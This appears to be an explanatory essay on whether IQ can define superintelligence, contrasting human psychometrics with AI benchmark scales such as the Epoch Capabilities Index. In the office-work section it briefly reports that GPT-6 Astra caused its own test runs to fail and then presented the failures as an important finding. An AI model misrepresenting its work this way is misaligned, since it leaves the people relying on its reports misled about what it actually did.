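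Michell argues that whether intelligence is a quantity is an open question, so "twice as intelligent" has no established meaning. Even if intelligence is a quantity, IQ scores can't show that one person has twice as much of it as another, because the scale has no true zero. Test publishers chose a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 for convenience. Had they chosen 500 and 100, a person who now scores 200, double the average, would score 1,167, or 2.3 times the average, without being any more intelligent. Any ratio of IQ scores, including the poll's "ten times", depends on that choice of numbers.

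This is why horsepower is the wrong comparison for IQ. Power is a quantity, and an engine with twice the power can lift twice the weight at the same speed, so engineers can define a horsepower in watts without reference to horses. But an IQ point has no size without a norm group. Brock finds the same assumption in an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the value of "linearly increasing intelligence". The phrase makes sense only if equal steps on some scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

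### What a ranking can still do

Most psychologists kept using IQ, and they had reasons. In 1904 Edward Thorndike, a founder of American mental testing, wrote that measuring people by relative position could be as exact as measuring them in units. Michell thinks this is wrong, because knowing that someone falls between two other people never locates them as precisely as a ratio to a unit would. But he grants that tests may be useful in practice, and a ranking is often all an employer or school needs.

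Test rankings remain informative well above the average. In Nautilus, the physicist Stephen Hsu describes a study that gave the SAT, an American university admissions test, to children under 13 and followed the top 1% into middle age. The highest scorers, at about one in 10,000, were six times as likely as the lowest scorers in the group to have been awarded a patent, and 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science or engineering. Hsu (2014) argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that even a flawed measure is useful if it correlates with intelligence, and he has a good case at these levels. But the study could separate the children because a harder test already existed and older students had taken it. We have no comparable group on which to calibrate a test for minds above the human range.

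Some psychometricians reject Michell's charge. *Scientific Measurement* defends the Rasch model, which predicts a person's chance of solving a question from the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. On this view, the model tests whether a single measurable variable lies behind the answers, rather than assuming that one does, because people's answers may fail to fit. A good fit is a reason to trust a scale over the range where people have answered the questions, but it can't show what a score of 250 would mean, because nobody has come near that score.

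A ranking can therefore support the claim that a system beats every human on some test, and an IQ threshold near 195 would be enough for that, at least in principle. But it can't show by how much the system wins. Bostrom and most of the other writers want a superintelligence to exceed people "greatly" or "vastly", and the options of 250, 460 and 2,280 were attempts to put a number on that margin, which the IQ scale can't measure.

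### Stephen Hsu's IQ of 1,000

Hsu's Nautilus article extrapolates the scale furthest. He argues that an ideal combination of gene variants already found in humans could produce people with IQs "of order 1,000, if the scale were to continue to have meaning".

Researchers who searched the DNA of more than 100,000 people found no variant worth even one IQ point. Since genes do account for much of the difference between people, Hsu reasons that there must be thousands of variants with tiny effects, and he puts the number at about 10,000. He also argues that the effects mostly add up. Each person is then like 10,000 coin tosses in which every head raises ability slightly. The average is 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations. The IQ formula converts this to a score of 1,600, while Hsu gives the figure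 as "more than 1,000".

The figure is shaky even if we accept the scale. To estimate the number of variants, Hsu compared the DNA of pairs of people and looked for extra differences between those whose abilities lay further apart. He found about 40 per standard deviation, against random fluctuations of 50 to 100, so the data mainly suggest that the number isn't much larger than 10,000. The estimate also ignores how common each variant is, as Hsu openly acknowledges. In a simplified model elsewhere in the same paper, the harmful version of each gene is rare, and the average person already has 9,000 of the 10,000 helpful ones. Having 100 fewer harmful variants than average raises a person by about three standard deviations. Removing all 1,000 would therefore raise the average person by about 30, to an IQ of 550, which is more than a thousand points below the larger estimate. Both estimates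 also assume that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone yet born. In the simplified model, almost everyone has between 800 and 1,200 harmful variants, and the engineered person would have none.

Hsu's best evidence that selection can move a trait far outside its natural range comes from farming. After more than 100 generations of selection, maize bred for high oil content differs from maize bred for low oil content by about 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. This evidence is good, but breeders can weigh oil and count eggs, then calculate standard deviations afterwards. IQ has no unit other than the standard deviation. Even if a geneticist counted the helpful variants in Hsu's engineered person exactly, they would have no way to check whether that person's intelligence was 30 or 100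 standard deviations above the average.

Hsu concedes that IQ scores may have no meaning in this range. He is confident only that such a person's ability would far exceed that of anyone who has ever lived. If he is right, the person belongs above 200 on the scale, but we could not use any test or population to determine whether the score should be 550, 1,000 or 1,600.

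## What a high IQ score would show about a machine

In *Cognitive superpowers*, the sixth chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines that we could somehow establish that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and writes that "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do."

He argues that a measure of intelligence is useful if it shows what a system can do, and that an IQ score shows this only through known correlations with practical results. For example, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs. But we know these correlations only for people, so we would learn almost nothing about the AI from the figure of 6,455. We couldn't even conclude that it had the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it might be a set of special-purpose algorithms that solve typical test questions superhumanly well and do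 little else.

Whether a measure has to show what a system can do depends on what the measure is for. Bostrom wanted to know whether a machine could take control of the world, so he replaced IQ with a list of strategically important tasks. He granted that tests designed for machines might be useful to scientists and AI developers. But deciding whether a system is superintelligent requires knowing what it can do, because every definition from Good's to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is about performance at intellectual work.

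*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, objects that Bostrom himself treats intelligence as a single quantity, much like IQ, when he describes how an AI might improve itself faster and faster. According to the essay, we can easily imagine a machine that passes IQ tests but is useless at building better AIs. A commenter replied that a few features of a mind might account for nearly all its reasoning ability, and that an AI could improve several of them at once. The objection is a problem for Bostrom's account of self-improvement but not for his argument about IQ, which relies on much the same example.

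### How well IQ predicts job performance

By itself, a score shows only that the test taker can answer the questions on the test. Few people need pattern puzzles solved, so employers who use such tests rely on the correlation between scores and job performance, known as the test's predictive validity. This correlation is 0 if scores don't help predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

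For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between mental ability test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, which reviewed only studies from this century, found a correlation of 0.22 across 153 samples and 40,740 people.

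If scores and job performance both follow the bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that 67% of people with above-average scores also do their jobs better than average. The share is 60% at a correlation of 0.31 and 57% at 0.22, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

Most of the dispute over these figures concerns a correction for range restriction. Suppose a firm hires only applicants who score above 110, then checks whether its employees' scores predict how well they work. The low scorers are missing, so the correlation comes out weaker than it would among all applicants. If scores among applicants spread *U* times as widely as among employees, the simplest correction turns the employees' correlation *r* into

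$$r_c = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}$$

With *U* at 1.5, for example, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36.

Researchers can measure *U* when they test applicants first and record their performance later. But in about 80% of studies, they test people who already work at the firm, and they usually don't know how the firm chose them. Earlier reviews applied the correction from the applicant studies to these employees too. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that this inflated the results. Firms had almost never used the test in question to hire those employees, so their scores should vary nearly as much as the applicants' scores.

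Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the data show otherwise. About 88% of the studies behind the lower estimate used a US government aptitude test whose manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter had calculated from those figures that employees' scores were 0.67 times as spread out as those of the whole workforce, which makes *U* about 1.5. Sackett's team told other critics, in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, that they favour a correction wherever the necessary information exists. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the 2022 ranking of hiring methods "flawed and misleading", and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defend the use of ability tests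 in hiring.

Both sides agree that IQ-type tests predict job performance to some extent, which is all Bostrom's argument needs. The lower estimates strengthen his case, because they mean a score gives only a rough idea of what even a human can do. Tests closer to the job do somewhat better on Sackett's figures, with 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, though work samples, at 0.33, are barely ahead of ability tests. A general test is useful partly because employers can give it to applicants who have never done the job. That matters much less with an AI system, because a developer can run copies of it on the work itself.

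The human correlation between IQ and job performance also becomes useless at extreme scores. An IQ of 6,455 is 424 standard deviations above the mean. If we extend the straight line that fits the human data, a correlation of 0.31 puts the AI's job performance 131 standard deviations above average, and no employer could say what an accountant that good would do differently.

### Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

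Before accepting that a reasoning test measures reasoning in a machine, psychologists would ask for evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two kinds of evidence. Scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, a history quiz (discriminant validity). Otherwise, the two tests may only be measuring how good a model is at benchmarks in general.

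Evidence of this kind comes from a particular population, and it carries over to another only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. For a single question, this requires that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability})$$

In other words, two test takers with the same ability must have the same chance of answering correctly, whichever group they belong to.

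A person asked what comes next in the sequence 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 might notice that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, add 12, and answer 42. A program of a dozen lines can get the same answer mechanically. It subtracts each number from the next to make a new row, repeats this until all the numbers in a row are equal or only one is left, and then adds the last number of each row to get the next number in the sequence.

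Given the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 next, a person who recognizes the prime numbers answers 13, but the program follows its procedure and answers 22.

Suppose that 60% of people with average reasoning ability solve the first question. The program solves it every time, although it can't reason about anything else, so the equation doesn't hold. People who solve such series usually spot other patterns too, so when a person answers 42, we have some reason to expect the same of them. The same answer from the program shows only that it can subtract and add.

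Language models are far more capable than this program, but the tasks that are hard for them also differ from those that are hard for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, most of them from 2025, on versions of three psychological tests. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test taker works out the missing cell in a grid of patterns. People average 81% on the picture version, but a small group of volunteers averaged about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols. The two versions contain different puzzles, so the drop in people's scores alone would mean little, but the models scored higher with the letters and symbols than with the pictures.

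In another test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen a box without reason. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. When they could see a full record of their moves, they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures.

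Haznitrama and colleagues then checked whether the models did worse under the same conditions as people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in this respect about as closely as people resembled one another. The other eight models either showed no relation to the human pattern or did relatively well where people did badly. These comparisons are rough because each human group had only nine to eleven people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the strongest of the ten models, so more recent models may resemble people even more closely.

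### High scores without general ability

In 2003, about a decade before Bostrom's book, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe of Monash University in Australia described a program much like his bundle of special-purpose algorithms. It had fewer than a thousand lines of code and scored close to 100, the human average, on several published IQ tests. The program recognized common types of question, such as number series, and applied a ready-made method to each, but it had no use outside IQ tests.

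Current language models can solve IQ-test puzzles, and they can also write software and prove theorems. A high score may still exaggerate a model's ability at the puzzles, because the answers may have been in its training data. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported two results from Tracking AI for o3. The model scored 136 on a public test from the high-IQ society Mensa Norway, but only 116 on Tracking AI's unpublished questions, a score that one person in seven exceeds. Some of the gap could reflect a difference in difficulty between the tests, but training on the public one is an obvious possible explanation.

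Other studies have found direct signs that models were trained on published tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall items from four widely used psychological questionnaires, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a desired score. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark of academic knowledge, and classed 13.8% as contaminated, meaning they had probably appeared in training data. Reddy estimated that this raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, depending on the subject. That gain is modest, but two or three extra right answers on Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles could noticeably raise an IQ score.

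Models have become much better at this kind of puzzle since then, and memorization can't explain all of the progress. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished questions, a score o3 had reached only on the public test fifteen months earlier. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, had already found a pronounced upward trend in an analysis that covered both tests.

The public test can no longer distinguish between the highest-scoring models. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro were tied in April for the "world's highest AI IQ", with 145. According to Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* page, the test gives scores only between 85 and 145. Both models therefore reached the top of the scale, and the tie doesn't show that they are equally good.

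Low scores can mislead as well. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists a 2025 score of 63 for the version of GPT-4o that reads images. That is below the lowest score Mensa Norway itself gives, and in a person it would suggest an intellectual disability. Yet GPT-4o could translate between dozens of languages and write working programs. It may have scored low because it had trouble seeing the patterns, since models of that generation often misread images.

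Some published IQ figures for AI don't come from IQ tests. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post from 2026, calculates how rare a person would have to be to match a model in one field, then converts that rarity to an IQ using the bell curve. A perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which about one American in eight million achieves, becomes a "Math-IQ" of 177. But the conversion loses information, because a reader can't tell from "177" that the model solved all six Olympiad problems.

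### Whether machines have a general factor

A short set of puzzles can predict a person's other abilities because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, the pattern that *g* summarizes. If machines showed the same pattern, a machine's score on one test would help predict its scores on others. Several researchers have looked for this pattern by treating AI models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests.

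Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He scaled the scores so that each benchmark contributed one unit of variance, and calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the five scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 4.5 of the 5 units of variance, or 90%.

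Other studies also find a strong general factor:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are well above the roughly 40% that *g* accounts for in people, but part of the difference comes from progress over time. If we tested children aged five to fifteen on arithmetic, vocabulary and running, the three scores would correlate because older children do better at everything. Similarly, newer models beat older ones on every benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's upward trend, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

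The fall in Krakauer's title is a decline in the factor's share over three periods, measured on four of the benchmarks. The share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer suggests that developers at first all took the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialize. That is plausible, but four models are too few to test for a second factor, and he found no statistically reliable one in any of the larger groups.

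Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. The general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. If the remainders vary equally, their correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

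Kearns doubts that the general factor represents an ability at all, and argues that it is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better on every benchmark, which is enough to produce a general factor. In a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, the leading factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. But in Ilić and Gignac's much larger sample, size explained only a quarter of the variation in the factor. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say that the factor measured achievement rather than intelligence.

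For prediction, whether the factor exists matters more than what causes it. If large models are better at everything, a high score on one benchmark still suggests high scores on the others, just as IQ predicts job performance although nobody knows what causes *g*.

### How much a general factor would help

Critics' best reply to Bostrom is that a machine's test score now has some predictive value, even if the machine solves the questions differently from humans. In 2014 nobody could have measured how a machine's test score relates to its other abilities, because there was no population of general-purpose machines to study. Now there are hundreds of language models, and their scores on different tests correlate strongly.

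Some of the evidence supports this. Ruan and colleagues reduced seven benchmark scores to three components and used them to predict how models would do on complex tasks outside those seven benchmarks. They forecast stronger models' results from weaker models' results more accurately than they could from size or computing power alone. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between models' overall results on the three psychological tests and their average on 11 standard benchmarks. Because the study covered only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, but even 0.5 is higher than most estimates of IQ's correlation with job performance.

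The evidence is much weaker for the kind of puzzle that most AI "IQs" come from. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, though the sample is again too small to rule out a fairly strong link with general performance. They correlated at 0.87 with another benchmark of visual puzzles, but that figure comes from six models. The study suggests that a model's score on visual puzzles may mainly reflect its skill at that kind of puzzle. Even if there is a general factor across benchmarks, a particular test may not measure it well.

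These studies also compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. The research on hiring compared people's scores with their later job performance, which is the kind of practical result Bostrom was asking about. A model could do well on every benchmark in Krakauer's set and still be poor at running a month-long project, which none of them tests.

The correlations also apply only to machines like the ones in the sample. If a general-purpose language model from 2026 scores 136 on unpublished puzzles, we can guess that it also writes decent code, because other recent models with high scores do. We can't guess this if we know only the score, since the machine might be a successor to Sanghi and Dowe's program. Bostrom's AI with an IQ of 6,455 has an unknown design and a score far beyond any model in these studies, so we couldn't use their correlations to infer whether it could hold a conversation.

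## Psychometric methods redesigned for AI

Psychometricians can apply their methods to AI without using IQ tests. They can measure several abilities separately, combine the results, and estimate a question's difficulty from who gets it right. In late 2025, researchers used these methods to score AI systems without a human norm group. These scores are a much better basis than IQ for a numerical definition of superintelligence.

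### A battery of ten abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts mental abilities into three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a short list of digits, at the bottom. Psychologists built this hierarchy with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

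*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence to test whether an AI is an AGI. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. The test gives ten broad abilities 10 points each and divides each ability into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each. Sample questions include whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and what net force acts on an object moving at constant velocity.

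| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

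GPT-5's weakest ability was long-term memory storage, which means learning something new and retaining it. The tasks include remembering the plot of a film and following a user's preferences over time. GPT-5 scored zero points for memory storage and only three for speed.

This profile is far more informative than an IQ. It shows that GPT-5 could do calculus but could not retain what a user had told it the week before, and neither finding depends on how other test takers performed. The test has no fixed set of questions, so developers can't simply train a model on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two assessors might therefore give the same model different scores.

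The ten abilities come from patterns in people's test scores, and machines need not share those patterns. A person who had never been able to store new memories could not have learned calculus, yet GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. The abilities are still a useful checklist of things people can do, even if the theory behind them doesn't explain how a machine's abilities relate to each other.

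A high or low AGI Score doesn't settle whether a system meets other definitions of AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper found that the claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under the battery of ten abilities, because a system can outperform people on many tasks and still have no long-term memory.

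### Why a full score cannot mark superintelligence

An AGI Score of 100% means a system can do everything on the list as well as a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults because they wanted to define human-level AI. A system that only matches a well-educated adult would therefore get the same score as one that outperforms every living scientist.

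GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the later model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This could not raise its score above GPT-5's, because ten points is the maximum.

Removing the cap would make the problem worse. The speed ability includes simple arithmetic, which any computer does millions of times faster than a person. If a system could earn points in proportion to its lead over people, its speed score alone would lift the average above any threshold, even if it failed everything else. A battery for superintelligence would need much harder tasks in each of the ten abilities, and someone would have to decide which tasks are hard enough.

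### How to average an uneven profile

The plain average also hides weak abilities when every score is capped. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that it lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He replaces it with a generalised mean. If a system scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ on *n* abilities, then

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

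When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest abilities count for more, and for very large negative values $M_p$ approaches the lowest score. At *p* = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the geometric mean takes its place, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. Fourati doesn't pick one value of *p*. He averages over the range from −1 to 1:

$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

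Suppose one system scores 50% on all ten abilities, while another scores 90% on five and 10% on the other five. Both average 50%. At *p* = −1, the uneven system gets only 18%, because the average of 1/90 and 1/10 is 1/18, and the reciprocal of that is 18.

| Value of *p* | Even profile | Uneven profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 50% | 30% |
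| −0.5 | 50% | 22.5% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 50% | 18% |
| **Coherence score** | **50%** | **31.5%** |

By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, far below their AGI Scores of 27% and 57%.

The 24% depends heavily on a technical choice, however. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero would make $M_p$ zero for every *p* at or below 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36%. A system with either score couldn't remember anything useful, yet using 1% raises the result by half. Fourati points out that 24% is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two different tests to match.

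Whether one ability can compensate for another depends on the work. A model with no long-term memory can still prove a theorem in one sitting, but it will struggle with a month-long project unless it keeps good notes, so no single value of *p* is right for both jobs. Fourati's measure is still a better guide to broad capability than the plain average, which matters because most definitions of superintelligence require a lead in nearly every field. It has the same ceiling, however, since no mean of scores capped at 100% can exceed 100%.

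### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory does remove the ceiling. Examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. It gives each student an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* on the same scale, and links them with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope *a* determines how quickly that chance rises as ability increases. If all questions have the same slope, the model is called the Rasch model.

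Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treating each model as a student and each benchmark as a single question. The probability becomes the model's expected score on the benchmark. They call the method stitching because it joins benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them.

Suppose an old model gets 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The formula gives 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below, so the hard benchmark is two units harder than the easy one. If a new model gets 73% on the hard benchmark, its ability must be two units above the old model's and three units above the easy benchmark's difficulty. We can therefore predict that the new model would get about 95% on the easy benchmark without testing it there.

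Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They then computed the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fitted those scores. The calculation used no human norm group or release dates, but newer models still came out higher. GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

These numbers are meaningful only relative to one another, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change the formula's predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. Epoch AI, the research organization where three of the five authors worked, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

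The index has no maximum score. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the same publication.

These scores look like IQs, but a point on this scale has a clearer meaning. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whether the model starts at 130 or 170. This factor is constant only if the logistic curve is the right model. As with IQ, the zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

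### From a score to a chance of success

Epoch AI gives an example with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. One is ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. The other is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08. A model with a score of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty. On ARC-AGI its expected score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.21 \times 4.6}} = 0.72$$

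In other words, it should solve about 72% of the puzzles. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Index score | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (GPT-5) | 72% | 59% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.3% | 87% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 99.8% | 91% |

The top two models are five points apart, which on ARC-AGI amounts to about one puzzle in 200. A benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 172 would separate them easily, with expected scores of 35% and 60%. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting tradeoff for test designers. A set of 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level but nothing elsewhere, while spreading the questions out covers more levels but gives noisy results because there are few questions at each.

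A single index score can also predict a model's results on many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini with a score of about 142 got 78% on a mock exam for a high-school mathematics competition but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. A machine's IQ score doesn't provide such predictions, so the index largely answers Bostrom's objection.

### What the index predicts outside its benchmarks

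Ho and colleagues also tested whether their estimates of AI models' abilities predict time horizons, which they had not used to calculate those estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task usually takes people. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest. Estimated ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

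This is good evidence that combining benchmarks works better than relying on one. Still, as with the general factor, some of the agreement comes from general progress over time. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a five-point gain roughly doubled a model's time horizon. If that has held, Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 means a time horizon about 28 times as long.

Ordinary office work is a harder test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a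 limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the two models that now lead the index, and neither met the standard. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the Claude models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Someone who knew only the score of 174 could not have predicted that the same system would both fall short of the standard and achieve these results.

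One problem is that a single number stands for many abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering when it came out. Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but three points ahead in software engineering.

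### Questions hard enough for a superintelligence

The scale has no upper limit, but each benchmark has a maximum score, and a result near that maximum gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including the top tier of FrontierMath, were still well beyond the best models. Within a year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a benchmark of hacking tasks.

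Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if the model has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as correcting for guessing. A superintelligence that scored above 90% on every benchmark would therefore have no index score until someone wrote harder tests.

People can still write tests that are hard for the best AI models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers chip design, finance, biology and other valuable fields, and the best model scored 12%. Tests like this can be extended further than the IQ scale, because AI developers produce stronger models to calibrate them on every few months, while IQ publishers have too few people who score high enough.

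However, the difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate while every model does badly on it, because all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties would produce much the same results. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Benchmark designers also need a way to mark the answers. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician could find, but not a plan to reform a health system, and superintelligence is supposed to include that kind of work too.

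### Where people belong on the scale

Every definition of superintelligence from Good's onwards compares machines with people, but the Epoch Capabilities Index ranks only machines. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

A single scale could not fit both people and AI models, because different benchmarks can rank them in opposite orders. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. For a single-scale version, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which solved the statistical problem but removed much of the evidence of what people do better.

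They then gave each test taker four abilities instead of one:

| Ability | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Work on long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on recent models |

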